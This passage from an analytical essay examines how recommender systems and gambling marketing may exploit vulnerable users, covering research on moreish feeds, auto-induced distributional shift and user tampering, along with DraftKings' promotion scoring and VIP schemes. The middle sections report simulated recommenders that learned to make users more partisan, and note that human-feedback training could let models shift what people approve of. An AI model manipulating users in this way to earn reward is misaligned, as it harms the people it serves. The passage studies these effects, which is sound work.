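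If the gloss lasted only a few days, the platform would earn more by offering A, because B would disappoint the user before the second payment. The same private information would then help the user avoid a bad product. Acemoglu and colleagues prove both results in a more general model, where gloss fades at a random time. The platform's information makes users better off when gloss tends to fade fast enough and worse off when it lasts long enough. The platform's profit rises in both cases.

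They also find that more choice can hurt users. If gloss lasts and users can't easily tell products apart at first, a larger catalog gives the platform more glossy products to choose from. Makhdoumi added that once a customer sees through one product, the platform can switch to another, according to *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers* from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business.

This model suggests that it matters how long customers take to realize they have made a mistake. Someone who chooses a dull film knows within two hours, but a borrower may think a loan is manageable until the third renewal.

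The harm depends on users not realizing that the platform knows which products are glossy. They therefore learn nothing from its choice of what to offer. Acemoglu and colleagues show that if users treated any surprising recommendation as a warning, the platform might be unable to use its extra information at all. The researchers assume a single platform and leave competition for later work. Makhdoumi doubts that competition would help much, and thinks it could make things worse if a user joins several platforms that each exploit the same data.

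### When the user's impulses and plans conflict

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) makes the clearest argument that exploitation needs no intent. It models a platform that is trying to make its users happy, and compares it to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The host sees only that the chips are gone, and can't tell whether the guest loved them or was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

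In their model, a user looks at posts or videos one at a time. An impulsive side reacts first. If the current item appeals to it, which happens with probability p, the user goes on to the next one automatically. Otherwise a considered side decides whether to stay. After each item there is a probability q that the considered side is still interested. While it is interested, each item gives the user a value v on average, but takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. Once it loses interest, further items give no value and still take time. The expected results are:

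session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items the user wanted to see, and the second covers the extra items they saw on impulse. Both kinds lengthen the session, but the impulse items reduce the benefit.

If v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the user's considered interest lasts for 10 items on average and produces 10 units of benefit. The platform could then make its feed more "moreish" (the paper's word for content that makes people want one more item) without improving it.

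| Chance that impulse continues (p) | Average items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 11 | 9 |
| 80% | 14 | 6 |
| 90% | 19 | 1 |
| 91% (exactly 10/11) | 20 | 0 |

A platform that measures only time spent would count each change as an improvement, even though the feed that keeps the user longest gives them no benefit at all. If the platform goes slightly beyond that point, the user expects to be worse off for opening the app and stops using it, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". Session length shows no sign of a problem until the user quits.

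Someone who gets a lot from the platform, perhaps because their friends are there, will put up with more unwanted scrolling before they quit. So a feed tuned to lengthen each user's sessions could take away most of the benefit for the people who had the most to gain.

The result doesn't hold when longer sessions come from better content. If the platform raises v and q and leaves p at zero, time spent and benefit rise together, so maximizing one maximizes the other. Often, though, more moreish content is also somewhat more enjoyable, so a little of it can help the user and a lot can harm them. Session length can't show which side of that turning point a platform is on, so the platform would need other evidence, such as asking people afterward whether the time was well spent.

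The model understates how much platforms can harm users, because it assumes that users correctly predict how they will feel about a visit and stay away if it will leave them worse off. Mollie, the hotel reservationist, played slot machines even though she knew she would lose. Kleinberg and colleagues note that moreishness differs from addiction, in which past use also changes how a person will feel with or without more of the product. An addicted person's benefit could fall well below zero before they quit.

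### Systems that gain by changing the customer

A system that deals with the same people many times could gain by changing them, as well as by exploiting weaknesses they already have. Suppose a news site judges its recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks. The score can rise because the predictions get better or because the readers become more predictable. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study the second possibility in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own incoming data. The recommender might cause such a shift by changing what readers like or by driving away those whose tastes are hard to predict. Some shifts are welcome, as when a collision alarm causes drivers to have fewer collisions.

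A short-sighted system should have no reason to change anyone, since the reward comes later. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a learner could give up half a point in one round to gain a full point in the next. They set the learner to count only the current round, so it should never have given up the half point, and with an ordinary training method it almost never did.

The researchers then added an outer loop, a second layer of training that runs many copies of the learner and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large groups, the learners often came to make the sacrifice, although each was still set to count only the current round. A copy that made the sacrifice in one round had probably also made it in the round before, so it had points from that earlier sacrifice when the outer loop selected the best copies. Q-learning, another standard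 method, which estimates the value of each possible action, kept making the sacrifice in three of five runs without any outer loop.

Companies may run outer loops without calling them that. A marketing team might build several models, each trained only to predict responses to the next email, and keep the one that earned the most over the quarter. That choice would favor a model that happened to make its customers more profitable over time.

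In a simulated news recommender, Krueger and colleagues found that the outer loop improved predictions faster than ordinary training did, but also more quickly changed readers' interests and the mix of readers who stayed. The simulation assumed that showing people a topic always increased their interest in it, and that people who disliked the recommendations came back less often. The experiment therefore shows that a training method can speed up such changes, but not how easily real readers change. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that predicted more than about 60% of clicks correctly. Moving each learner between separate copies of the environment, so that it couldn't benefit from its own earlier effects, largely fixed the problem in the simple game but didn't work well in the news simulation.

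In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) used Q-learning to train a recommender to plan ahead, giving it credit for later clicks. The recommender showed each simulated user 30 political posts from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources and earned a reward for every click. Kasirzadeh and Evans drew on social media research to give the users one relevant weakness: posts from the opposing side made partisans more partisan.

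The recommender learned to get more clicks by making users more partisan. It first showed a left-wing user mostly left-wing and centrist posts, which revealed the user's leaning. It then switched to right-wing posts, although a strongly left-wing user initially clicked on these only 10% of the time, compared with 40% for left-wing posts. By the second half of the interaction, the user had become more partisan and clicked on left-wing posts more often, and the recommender returned to showing them. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it used similar strategies on simulated users that were not in its training data.

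Kasirzadeh and Evans define this behavior, which they call user tampering, without reference to intent. A system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on people's tastes. Researchers can simulate both cases and compare them, but a company can't do this directly with real customers.

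The recommender left the centrist user's opinions alone because nothing it could show that user would have changed them. A simple policy that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most-clicked source scored about as well as the recommender. Tampering was hardly necessary for a good score, yet repeated training kept producing it. The simulation used only five training users and three news sources, so it shows that a system can learn to tamper but provides little evidence of how often commercial systems do.

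Krueger and colleagues pointed out that training on human feedback carries the same risk, since a system can earn more approval by changing what people approve of. Researchers have since tested this possibility on language models.

Neither group studied gambling, but the $20 bonus shows how the incentive could arise there. The casino loses $5 whenever it sends the bonus to an ordinary customer, so a system that plans one month ahead won't send it. But suppose the bonus turns one ordinary customer in 100 into a compulsive gambler, who then brings in $100 a month. If such customers stay for a year, each bonus brings in an average of $12 in later revenue, and a system that plans a year ahead will send it to everyone. If they go broke or quit within a month, the bonus brings in only $1 and still isn't worth sending. The casino breaks even if they stay five months.

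## Does the money come from vulnerable people?

The Gambling Commission has asked British gambling companies how much of their revenue comes from customers with gambling problems, but their answers are confidential (Wardle, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2022, *Is the economic model of gambling dependent on problem gambling?*). Outsiders have had to estimate the share from surveys, bank records and the few sets of customer accounts that companies have released. Research on loot boxes relies mainly on surveys of players.

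### A few customers, most of the revenue

The Guardian used a freedom of information request to obtain figures that the Commission had collected from nine unnamed operators. At one of them, VIPs made up 2% of customers and 83% of deposits, according to Racing Post's *Bookmakers could face ban on VIP status for big-spending customers*. Regulus Partners, the consultancy that warned against banning VIP schemes, wrote in SBC News that the 83% looked "a little suspect", partly because The Guardian's own graph didn't show it. Deposits are also only a rough guide to revenue, since a customer who deposits £1,000 and later withdraws £950 has been worth £50 to the company.

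The Commission estimated that about 3,760 of some 47,000 VIPs were problem gamblers. These 3,760 made up only 2.3% of all online problem gamblers, but they may have been losing far more than those outside the VIP schemes.

Better figures come from *Patterns of Play*, a research project for which seven large operators released account records for the year to June 2019. They held about 85% of Britain's online betting market and 37% of its online gaming market, which covers slots, casino games and bingo. Forrest and McHale (2024) analyzed 139,152 of these accounts in *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*.

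Forrest and McHale ranked customers by how much they staked instead of how much they lost. A ranking by losses would have attributed more than 100% of revenue to the biggest losers, because their losses also pay for other customers' winnings.

| Customers, ranked by amount staked | Share of revenue | Least staked in the year |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 37% | £70,176 |
| Top 5% | 67% | £12,420 |
| Top 10% | 79% | £4,568 |
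| Top 20% | 89% | £1,389 |
| Bottom 50% | 0.5% | |

For comparison, Forrest and McHale cite a study of 339 American companies in which the top 20% of customers supplied 67% of sales on average. So spending is more concentrated in gambling than in ordinary business, but the 89% figure is perhaps less striking than it first appears.

Many of the top 20% are not heavy gamblers by normal standards. Someone just inside the top 20% probably loses about £100 a year. The top 1% typically lose a few thousand pounds a year, at a time when the median British household had £29,400 a year to spend.

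These figures are several years old, and the largest operators now rely less on some of their heaviest customers. One told the Gambling Commission that it had cut "high spending customers" from 19% to 5% of its income in three years, though it didn't define the term.

Video game revenue is similarly concentrated. In 2018, 5.5% of players supplied more than 67% of mobile game revenue, according to *Heavy spenders in digital games*. The industry calls its biggest spenders "whales", a word borrowed from casinos. Researchers define whales differently, so their figures are hard to compare.

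### Are the big spenders rich?

Forrest and McHale's data allow a closer look at Regulus's comparison with income tax. The top 1% of British income tax payers supply 28% of receipts and the top 5% supply 49%. Online gambling revenue is moderately more concentrated, with corresponding shares of 37% and 67%.

But some of the *Patterns of Play* data suggest that the heaviest gamblers and the biggest taxpayers are often different people. Customers in the most deprived fifth of areas accounted for 25% of online gaming losses, and those in the least deprived fifth accounted for 15%, according to NatCen, the research organization that ran the project. People in the least deprived areas would pay a larger share of income tax than those in the most deprived.

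Accounts in the least deprived areas lost about a third more on average, but there were fewer than half as many of them. Betting losses varied much less with deprivation, so the tax comparison fits betting better than casino games and slots. An area's deprivation is only a rough guide to a gambler's own finances, since some well-off gamblers live in poor neighborhoods.

Bank records give a better indication of what individuals can afford. Naomi Muggleton and colleagues studied anonymous data from a British bank on up to 6.5 million people over up to seven years. The top 1% of gamblers spent 58% of their income on gambling, and one in ten spent 8%, according to the University of Oxford's *Gambling research* (2021). High levels of gambling were associated with a 37% increase in mortality.

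The bank study is strong evidence that some gamblers spend ruinous amounts, since very few people can comfortably spend 58% of their income on any hobby. But it doesn't show how much of the industry's revenue comes from them, because the 58% is a share of income. A person who earns £12,000 a year and gambles away 58% of it loses about £7,000, and a person who earns £200,000 loses the same amount by gambling away 3.5%.

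Bank data cover every gambling operator that a person pays online. *Scaling Up the Evidence* (Murphy and Muggleton, 2025) points out that high-spending gamblers often use several, so any one company's records understate their losses. But bank data miss cash, which people with a gambling disorder may use to hide their gambling. A newer dataset of more than a million people has its own bias, because it includes only people who were applying for credit ratings.

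Spending can also be spread fairly evenly where harm is high. Forrest and McHale imagine a product on which 1,000 customers each spend £200 a week, which many of them may be unable to afford. *Gambling among indebted individuals* gives a real example, using Finnish bank transactions from a sample made up entirely of people in debt. The top 5% accounted for 54% of losses, while the top 5% of British online customers accounted for 67% of revenue. The two studies measured spending differently, but spending among people in financial trouble evidently need not be unusually concentrated.

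The most direct test is to measure how much heavy spenders and problem gamblers overlap. *Gambling consumption and harm* (Kesaite, Wardle and Rossow, 2023) describes a Finnish survey in which half the money came from 4.2% of gamblers. Of these top spenders, 29% had a gambling problem, compared with 2.8% of gamblers overall. Top spenders were about ten times as likely to have a problem, but most of them didn't have one.

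### The share that comes from problem gamblers

To test whether revenue depends on vulnerable people, researchers need to know who is vulnerable and what each person spends:

share of revenue = p × s₁ / [p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀]

Here p is the proportion of customers who screen positive for gambling problems, s₁ is their average spending and s₀ is everyone else's. If 10% of customers screen positive and lose £1,000 a year each, while the others lose £100, the 10% supply about 53% of revenue.

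Most British studies use the Problem Gambling Severity Index, or PGSI, to identify problem gamblers. Its nine questions include whether people have bet more than they could afford to lose and whether they have gone back another day to win back losses. Each answer scores from 0 to 3. A total of 8 or more counts as problem gambling, 3 to 7 as moderate risk and 1 or 2 as low risk.

In 2020, UK Parliament's *Time to act to reduce gambling related harm says Lords report* said that 60% of the gambling industry's profits came from "the 5%" who were problem gamblers or at risk of becoming so. The figure is an estimate for online gambling only. The House of Lords' *Gambling Harm* (2020) took it from a report by the think tank ResPublica. Howard Reed of Landman Economics calculated it for ResPublica by combining data on the time and money people spent gambling online, from a report by the accountancy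 firm PwC, with a 2015 national survey of how many people fell into each group on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI).

| Who counts as vulnerable | Share of the population | Share of online profits |
|---|---|---|
| Problem gamblers | 0.8% | 24% |
| Problem and moderate-risk gamblers | 1.8% | 42% |
| Problem, moderate-risk and low-risk gamblers | 4.5% | 59% |

More than a quarter of the widely quoted 60% comes from low-risk gamblers, whom the Lords report describes as having few or no identified negative consequences. Another Landman estimate, which the committee received as evidence, put the share from problem gamblers at 20%.

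The 5% is also a share of the whole population, including people who never gamble. The share is much larger among active customers. *Patterns of Play Technical Report 3* (Ashford, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) surveyed account holders at two of the seven operators, and about 65% of those who had gambled in the previous four weeks scored at least 1 on the PGSI. The sample left out occasional players, but it shows that the headline comparison depends heavily on whether non-gamblers are counted. If 65% of a company's active customers supplied 60% of its profits, their share of profits would be roughly proportionate to their numbers. Problem gamblers, however, made up only 10% of the same group, while Landman attributed 20% to 24% of profits to them.

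Wardle and colleagues asked regular British sports bettors about their spending and gambling problems. In the three months before the pandemic, the 13.1% who scored 3 or more on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI) accounted for about 28.5% of spending. Later in 2020, this group made up 14.1% of bettors and accounted for 43.5% of spending.

The share of spending by people who scored 3 or more rose sharply in a few months, but the published averages imply that their spending rose by only about 14%. Average spending by everyone else fell from roughly £400 to £255. If that average had stayed at £400, the share would have reached about 33% instead of 43.5%. In the earlier period, people who scored 1 or 2 had supplied unusually large shares of the money spent on online sports and horse racing. Wardle and colleagues suggest that some of these high spenders may have developed more serious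 problems by the second survey. When a bettor's score rises from 2 to 3, all of their spending moves from the lower-scoring group to the higher-scoring one.

The type of gambling makes a bigger difference than the date. For lotteries, the share of spending that came from people scoring 3 or more was only 1 or 2 percentage points higher than their share of players. In online casinos, they were about a third of players and accounted for around 90% of spending.

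Older studies abroad found shares ranging from 15% in the United States to 65% in Puerto Rico, with several Canadian and Australian estimates between 30% and 40%. The studies used different surveys and covered different kinds of gambling, so differences between countries don't fully explain the range.

### How the measurements change the answer

Most of these estimates depend on gamblers' recall, which is poor. Researchers asked 514 customers of an Australian betting site how much they had won or lost there over the previous 30 days, and only about 4% came within 10% of the true figure. In the hypothetical example above, if problem gamblers reported only half their losses and everyone else reported accurately, their estimated share would fall from 53% to 36%.

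Respondents may also understand "spending" differently. Wardle and colleagues think most of their respondents reported what they staked instead of what they lost. Forrest and McHale consider this a serious weakness, since earlier research on an online sports betting site found only a modest correlation between customers' stakes and their losses. People who stake the most tend to lose a smaller fraction of their stakes.

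A few large answers can dominate a survey's spending total. When Wardle and colleagues removed the most extreme reports of online casino spending, the share of spending from people scoring 3 or more fell from over 50 percentage points above their share of players to 21.5 points above. Removing those reports may not have improved the estimate, because the top 1% of online gaming accounts each staked more than £116,000 in a year, and a survey without very large figures would miss that part of the business. An earlier British survey capped monthly spending at about £500 for most activities, which probably made its estimates too low.

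The estimate depends just as much on who answers the survey. In the same example, if problem gamblers were twice as likely as others to take part, the estimated share would rise from 53% to 69%. Forrest and McHale suspect that online panels like the one Wardle and colleagues used contain too many problem gamblers. Wardle and colleagues checked theirs against a national random-sample survey and found similar rates among regular sports bettors, but higher rates for some other kinds of gambling.

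Leaving out occasional gamblers affects problem gamblers' share of customers much more than their share of revenue. If the example had another 100 customers who lost £1 each, problem gamblers' share of customers would halve, but their share of revenue would barely change.

Combining company account data with scores on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI) means researchers don't have to rely on people's memory of their gambling, but those who respond to the survey may not be representative. Ashford and colleagues linked 1,806 survey responses to the respondents' accounts. Of people who had used their account only for gaming, 21% were problem gamblers, compared with 6% of those who had used it only for betting. Among people who had lost more than £700 in the year, 24% thought they had had a gambling problem at some point, compared with 3% of those who had lost up to £100.

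But only 10.9% of those invited gave usable answers, and very few of them were extremely high spenders. The operators also left out customers whose accounts were closed or suspended, or who had barred themselves from gambling. The survey therefore probably missed many of the people in the worst trouble, as well as the people who supplied the most revenue.

An earlier study by Tom and colleagues, also described by Kesaite and colleagues, matched accounts at the online operator bwin with screening test results and attributed more than 70% of online casino revenue to people with gambling problems. Forrest and McHale note that it is unclear how the study treated customers who had won money, which can distort such figures. There are few other studies to check the result against. *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling* found only a couple that compared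 the same online players' accounts with their own reports of gambling problems.

Problem gamblers seem to supply a fifth to a quarter of British online gambling revenue overall, or about 40% if you include moderate-risk gamblers. Casino games probably depend on them much more heavily, and lotteries hardly at all. The claim that most of the industry's profit comes from vulnerable people is true only for particular products or with a very broad definition of vulnerability.

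### Loot boxes and problem gambling

Zendle and Cairns (2018), in *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, surveyed 7,422 gamers and found that those with more severe gambling problems spent more on loot boxes. About 5% of the variation in one measure was associated with differences in the other (η² = 0.054), compared with only 0.4% for other in-game purchases (η² = 0.004). The random contents of loot boxes therefore seem to matter, since the two figures should have been closer if problem gamblers simply spent more on everything in games.

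The 5% effect is above the 4% level that media researchers often treat as large enough to be of possible clinical interest, according to *Beyond loot boxes*, a later survey study. But neither figure is a share of revenue. The same 5% could arise if many players with mild problems each spent slightly more than average, or if a few with severe problems spent very large amounts.

Participants in the first survey had chosen to take part and knew what it was about, so gamers with strong feelings about loot boxes may have been keener to answer. In *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling*, Zendle and Cairns (2019) repeated the work with 1,172 gamers who had not volunteered for a study of loot boxes and didn't know its aims. The result was almost the same, at 0.051.

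*Loot box spending is associated with problem gambling but not mental wellbeing* found that players who bought loot boxes had an average problem gambling score of 2.20, compared with 1.07 for players who had encountered loot boxes in a game but bought none. The two groups' average wellbeing scores were nearly identical, at 46.1 and 45.8. This counts against the idea that loot boxes make the typical buyer miserable, but it is less informative about the biggest spenders, because a few badly harmed people would hardly change an average.

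### What the surveys can't show about cause

Some of the connection between spending and problem gambling arises because the PGSI, the test for problem gambling, counts overspending as a sign of it. Its questions cover whether people have bet more than they could afford, needed larger bets for the same excitement, or caused financial problems for their household. A person who loses heavily is more likely to say yes to all three, whatever led them to gamble.

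The timing also doesn't settle whether heavy spending leads to gambling problems or results from them. In the *Patterns of Play* survey, the spending came two years or more before the PGSI answers. But about half of the people who said they had ever had a gambling problem first noticed it more than three years before the survey, around when the spending records began or earlier.

How much the industry gains from gambling problems depends on what the same people would spend without them. If the sports bettors who scored 3 or more had spent only as much as the average for everyone else, total spending would have been about 18% lower before the pandemic and 34% lower in the later period. These figures probably overestimate the industry's gain, since people who develop gambling problems may have been keener on gambling to begin with and might have spent more than average anyway.

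The loot box surveys leave three explanations open. Buying loot boxes may lead players toward gambling, gambling problems may lead people to buy loot boxes, or something else may cause both. The second is the most worrying as a source of revenue, since it would mean that companies were making extra money from people's existing gambling problems.

The removal of loot boxes from *Heroes of the Storm*, an online team game, allowed a partial test of whether loot boxes themselves lead problem gamblers to spend more. *Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed* (Zendle, 2019) compared the spending of 112 players before and after the change. Problem gamblers generally appeared to spend significantly less in the game after the removal. If they had merely been careless with money, they could have bought the game's other items instead. The sample was small and the results were complicated,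 but they support a specific effect of loot boxes better than surveys alone could.

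## Do the systems single out vulnerable people? Gambling and in-game offers

On September 19, 2026, The New York Times published an investigation of marketing at DraftKings, one of the largest US betting companies. Its reporters drew on interviews with about 40 former employees and on internal research and messages, according to the Taiwanese news report *運動博彩AI應用惹議 麻州監管機構啟動全面評估* (方, 2026). The former employees described how DraftKings decided which customers should get more promotions.

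### The elasticity score

Economists call demand elastic when people respond strongly to a change in price. DraftKings staff used "elasticity" for a score that predicted how a casino customer would respond to promotions, so the score is closely related to uplift.

According to Defector's *The Gambling Companies Need Their Customers' Misery* (2026), the company's data scientists trained the model on past records, and Jayden Butts was the analyst whose job was to test it on real customers. Each week the model scored customers based on their recent activity. The company called those with below-average scores "inelastic" and marked them for fewer incentives, while the "elastic" ones stayed on the list. Butts told the Times that the core question was whether a person would "give us more than we're giving them".

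The model dates from 2023 and ranked players by how much they would lose per promotion, according to *NYT* (Tupikova, 2026), an article on the trade site iGaming Times. *DraftKings Is Using AI to Supercharge the Harms of Online Behavioral Advertising* (Nishar, 2026) criticizes it as a way to find losing gamblers and lure them back. Nishar's organization, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, wants a ban on all advertising based on people's behavior.

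But nearly everyone who plays casino games for long enough loses. Suppose a slot game keeps 5% of each dollar staked, on average. If a $50 bonus leads one customer to stake an extra $600, that customer loses an extra $30 on average and the casino is $20 worse off. If it leads another to stake an extra $4,000, that customer loses an extra $200 on average and the casino is $150 better off. For games like this, ranking people by expected loss per promotion mostly means ranking them by how much extra gambling the promotion causes, rather than by how unlucky they are. The people ranked highest may well be those who have trouble stopping once they start.

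The cutoff could matter too, because it would concentrate promotions on a few people if customers' responses are very uneven. Suppose nine customers would each lose an extra $10 after a promotion and a tenth would lose an extra $110. The average is $20, so a rule that selects only customers with above-average scores would select one person out of ten.

The former employees' accounts are good evidence that DraftKings built the score and tried it on customers, since the company defends the practice instead of denying that it exists. In a job advertisement for its "Promo Intelligence" team, DraftKings describes delivering "the right offer to the right customer at the right time". Nobody has published the share of elastic customers who had a gambling problem. If that share was no higher than among inelastic customers who gambled as much, the model was identifying keen gamblers rather than specifically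 those with a gambling problem.

### The protections that staff proposed

Two other former employees told the Times they had worried about such targeting exploiting problem gamblers. They said the company told them not to add any protections.

Another team used customer data to predict who might develop a gambling problem. Team member Jake Shannin said even simple rules gave a "better-than-guessing sense" of who would end up needing an intervention. In early 2025, the team prepared to present its model to company officials including Lori Kalani, the chief responsible gambling officer, but the meeting was canceled on the day it was scheduled. Two former employees said the company had also shelved two similar projects.

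Kalani confirmed that the company had decided against predictive technology for problem gambling, and called this a "collective decision" by its leaders. "We evaluated that it wasn't evidence-based," she told the Times, adding that the existing system was a "better methodology".

Her objection has some force, because "better than guessing" is a low standard. But how accurate a harm model must be depends on how the company uses it. Suppose the model flags 100 customers and 30 of them are problem gamblers. Closing all 100 accounts would be unfair to the other 70, but if the company left all 100 off the bonus list, those 70 would miss a bonus. DraftKings let an imperfect model decide who got promotions, so it's hard to see why it couldn't also use one to withhold them. One possible reason, which no one at the company has given, is that a record that a customer was probably addicted would be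 useful to that customer's lawyers.

These accounts come close to showing that managers rejected an effective harm check because it would have reduced revenue. Both sides agree that the company rejected the models but disagree about whether the models worked well, and no published document gives lost revenue as the reason.

The company could probably have checked whether the casino customers with the highest elasticity scores were also those most at risk of gambling problems. It had the scores, and by early 2025 it had a team that could estimate which customers were at risk.

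### What the company says

DraftKings denies that its marketing is unfair or targets customers improperly. Kalani told the Times that the tools former employees described were no different from those other companies use to attract customers. She also said that customers who bet within their means do so for entertainment.

The comparison with other companies' methods is fair, but a gambler who responds too strongly to a casino bonus can lose their rent money. The dispute is about people who bet more than they can afford, and Kalani's second point applies only to those who bet within their means.

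In November 2026, DraftKings answered three Democratic members of Congress who had asked about its VIP scheme and its use of AI. The company denied targeting likely losers but withheld figures on losses and revenue, according to Tupikova. The denial may be accurate if "targeting likely losers" means searching for customers with a record of losing, but it would be harder to defend if the phrase includes ranking customers by how much a promotion will make them lose. The withheld figures would show how much this distinction matters.

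### A reporter who bet like a problem gambler

A week after the Times story, ProPublica published the results of a test that began in the spring. Its reporter Jake Pearson started as a cautious $40 bettor and then imitated a problem gambler on DraftKings for ten weeks, at a cost of about $10,000.

About a week in, the day after the $1,800 night of loss chasing described earlier, DraftKings invited him to what amounted to a tryout for its VIP scheme. Pearson and Alcantara report that he lost thousands of dollars before he saw his first responsible gambling message, and that the law required that message regardless of how he had been betting. He clicked "I Understand" and carried on.

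By late May he was staking as much as $1,500 on a game and had moved from playoff basketball to live Czech table tennis. During a two-hour session in which he placed 64 bets on the French Open, he received a promotion on his phone offering to boost his profits if he bet on tennis. He also played 500 rounds of blackjack in a weekend, about half the bets he made in the ten weeks. *Federal and State Officials Ramp Up Scrutiny of DraftKings* (Pearson, 2026) adds that promotions kept encouraging him to bet after he had opted into tools meant to slow him down.

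The test covered one account. It's strong evidence that the company's safeguards didn't stop a customer who behaved this way, and that a classic warning sign didn't prevent a VIP invitation. It can't show that the warning sign led to the invitation, because a wealthy newcomer who calmly bet the same amounts might have received the same email on the same day. The tennis promotion may also have gone to everyone with the app.

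Someone could repeat the test with a comparison group. A hundred volunteers might each open an account and follow a script for a week, with every script staking the same total. Half would chase losses late at night, and half would spread their bets evenly. If 60% of the chasers and 30% of the others received VIP invitations, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. If both groups received invitations at the same rate, the company would appear to be responding only to the amount staked. The experiment would be expensive, and an ethics board might reasonably object to asking a hundred people to gamble.

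### A customer with a real addiction

Joe Early, a restaurant manager in his twenties, gambled in the way Pearson had imitated. Over two years he bet more than $1 million on DraftKings and lost more than $100,000, according to *He Lost Everything Betting on Sports — Except for VIP Perks at DraftKings* (Pearson, Simani and Park, 2026). He is now in recovery from a gambling addiction.

Soon after he joined, a DraftKings representative invited him three times to try the VIP scheme. He eventually reached "diamond", the scheme's second-highest level, and the company treated him to an event at the Boston Celtics' arena, where he shot baskets and met former players. On his way to diamond, he crossed thresholds that DraftKings says it uses to identify possible problem gamblers.

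DraftKings also sent Early nearly 300 responsible gambling messages, or one every two or three days on average. Early doesn't remember any of them interrupting his betting, and said he was "getting pummeled with promos at the same time". The company could evidently notice his behavior, but it kept sending him rewards despite the warning signs.

Early lost roughly 10% of what he staked. Americans staked nearly $167 billion on sports in 2025 and lost nearly $17 billion, also about 10%, so he seems to have been no worse at picking winners than the average bettor. His losses were large because he bet heavily, which the VIP scheme rewarded him for doing.

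### How customers become VIPs

Most accounts of how companies choose VIPs begin with how much a customer gambles. CT Insider reported that DraftKings gave one Connecticut customer a personal host because he wagered about $1 million a year (cited in Front Office Sports, *DraftKings Hit With $19K Fine for Unwinnable Connecticut Slot Game*).

Pearson and colleagues found that DraftKings customers rise through the VIP levels faster when they make riskier bets. A company has a commercial reason to reward long shots and combination bets, because it usually keeps a larger share of the money staked on them. If it keeps 5% of simple bets and 20% of combinations, it earns as much from a customer who stakes $1,000 on combinations as from one who stakes $4,000 on simple bets. People chasing losses may be especially drawn to long shots, since a big win is the quickest way to get even. The VIP levels could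 therefore favor these people even if the company considered only profit margins when it designed the rules.

Hosts then decide whom to contact and what to offer. They can see when a customer last opened the app and use credits to bring their most valued gamblers back, according to a press article reposted by Stop Predatory Gambling, a campaign group. But they may know little else about the customer. In *Sports Betting Sites Make It All Too Easy to Lose Everything*, an article published by Representative Salinas's office, a schoolteacher named Matt said that his DraftKings host texted him offers nearly every day, but that the company never asked about his job, his finances or any trouble with gambling. He turned down free tickets because people might have wondered how a teacher could afford the seats.

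Researchers have studied loyalty schemes less than their importance warrants. Michael Wohl, a psychologist, argued in *Loyalty Programmes in the Gambling Industry* (2018) that schemes which reward spending may disproportionately reward people with a gambling disorder, because they spend more. He also suggested using loyalty points to reward customers for setting limits. Alex Russell and colleagues (2018) followed about 200 regular Australian sports and race bettors and found that texts and emails from betting companies were associated with stronger intentions to bet and more betting. Companies may have sent more messages to people who were about to bet anyway, so the study alone doesn't show that the messages caused the betting.

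A VIP scheme that selected customers only by spending would still include a disproportionate number of vulnerable people. In the Finnish survey described earlier, people with gambling problems were about ten times as common among top spenders as among gamblers in general, so giving every top spender a host would concentrate hosts on problem gamblers to the same degree. But such a scheme would not single out vulnerable people, because it would treat a problem gambler the same as a millionaire who lost as much but had no gambling problem.

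### When a customer tries to stop

Unequal treatment may be easiest to find in offers to customers who have stopped betting. Suppose two people have each been losing $1,000 a month. One goes camping for two weeks, and the other deletes the app to try to quit. A marketing system records 14 days without a bet for both and sends each a free $50 bet. The camper may ignore it, but it gives the other person a reason to relapse. Because people with gambling problems repeatedly try to quit, a system that targets lapsed customers will send them more of these offers than it sends to contented customers who spend just as much.

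A former employee of FanDuel, DraftKings' main rival, told CBS News that the company also used customer data to target people who were taking a break and needed enticing back. He said colleagues admitted they knew what they should do about problem gamblers but didn't want "to slow them down from placing a bet". Joe Maloney, president of the Sports Betting Alliance, an industry group, answered that problem gamblers are few and that FanDuel gives customers tools to limit their bets and deposits. That reply doesn't address offers to people who are trying to stay away. The former employee's account comes from one person, and no published FanDuel records confirm or refute it.

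Kavita Fischer, a Pennsylvania psychiatrist, went into six-figure debt from online gambling losses. She told at least one gambling company that she had a problem and couldn't stop, according to The Wall Street Journal's *A Psychiatrist Tried to Quit Gambling. Betting Apps Kept Her Hooked* (2025). Fischer says her VIP host at DraftKings kept giving her credits even after she told him she should quit. The Wall Street Journal's *They Were VIP Gamblers With Betting Problems. Now, They're Suing DraftKings* reports that DraftKings gave her about $36,000 in betting credits in the first four months of 2023. When she was having trouble paying her mortgage and emailed to ask whether the company made loans, the host did reply with resources for problem gamblers.

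Fischer has sued DraftKings. According to Front Office Sports' *Lawsuit Says DraftKings VIP Program Preyed on Gambling Addicts*, she alleges that after the company made her a VIP in December 2022, she made 446 deposits between January 1 and April 2, nearly five a day, worth more than $208,000, and lost over $153,000. DraftKings told the Journal that loyalty schemes are common across many industries, that its own follows best practice, and that it is dedicated to promoting responsible play.

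If Fischer's account is right, the company can't claim it didn't know about her in particular, because she told her host. The case doesn't show whether an algorithm chose her. A host with a list of valuable customers and credits to give out could have done all of this without one.

### Lawsuits and official inquiries

Plaintiffs in several lawsuits go further than the former employees and claim that the companies deliberately target people with addictions. Baltimore sued DraftKings and FanDuel in April 2025 under its consumer protection law. The city alleges that the companies use customers' data to identify people with gambling disorders and then aim promotions at them.

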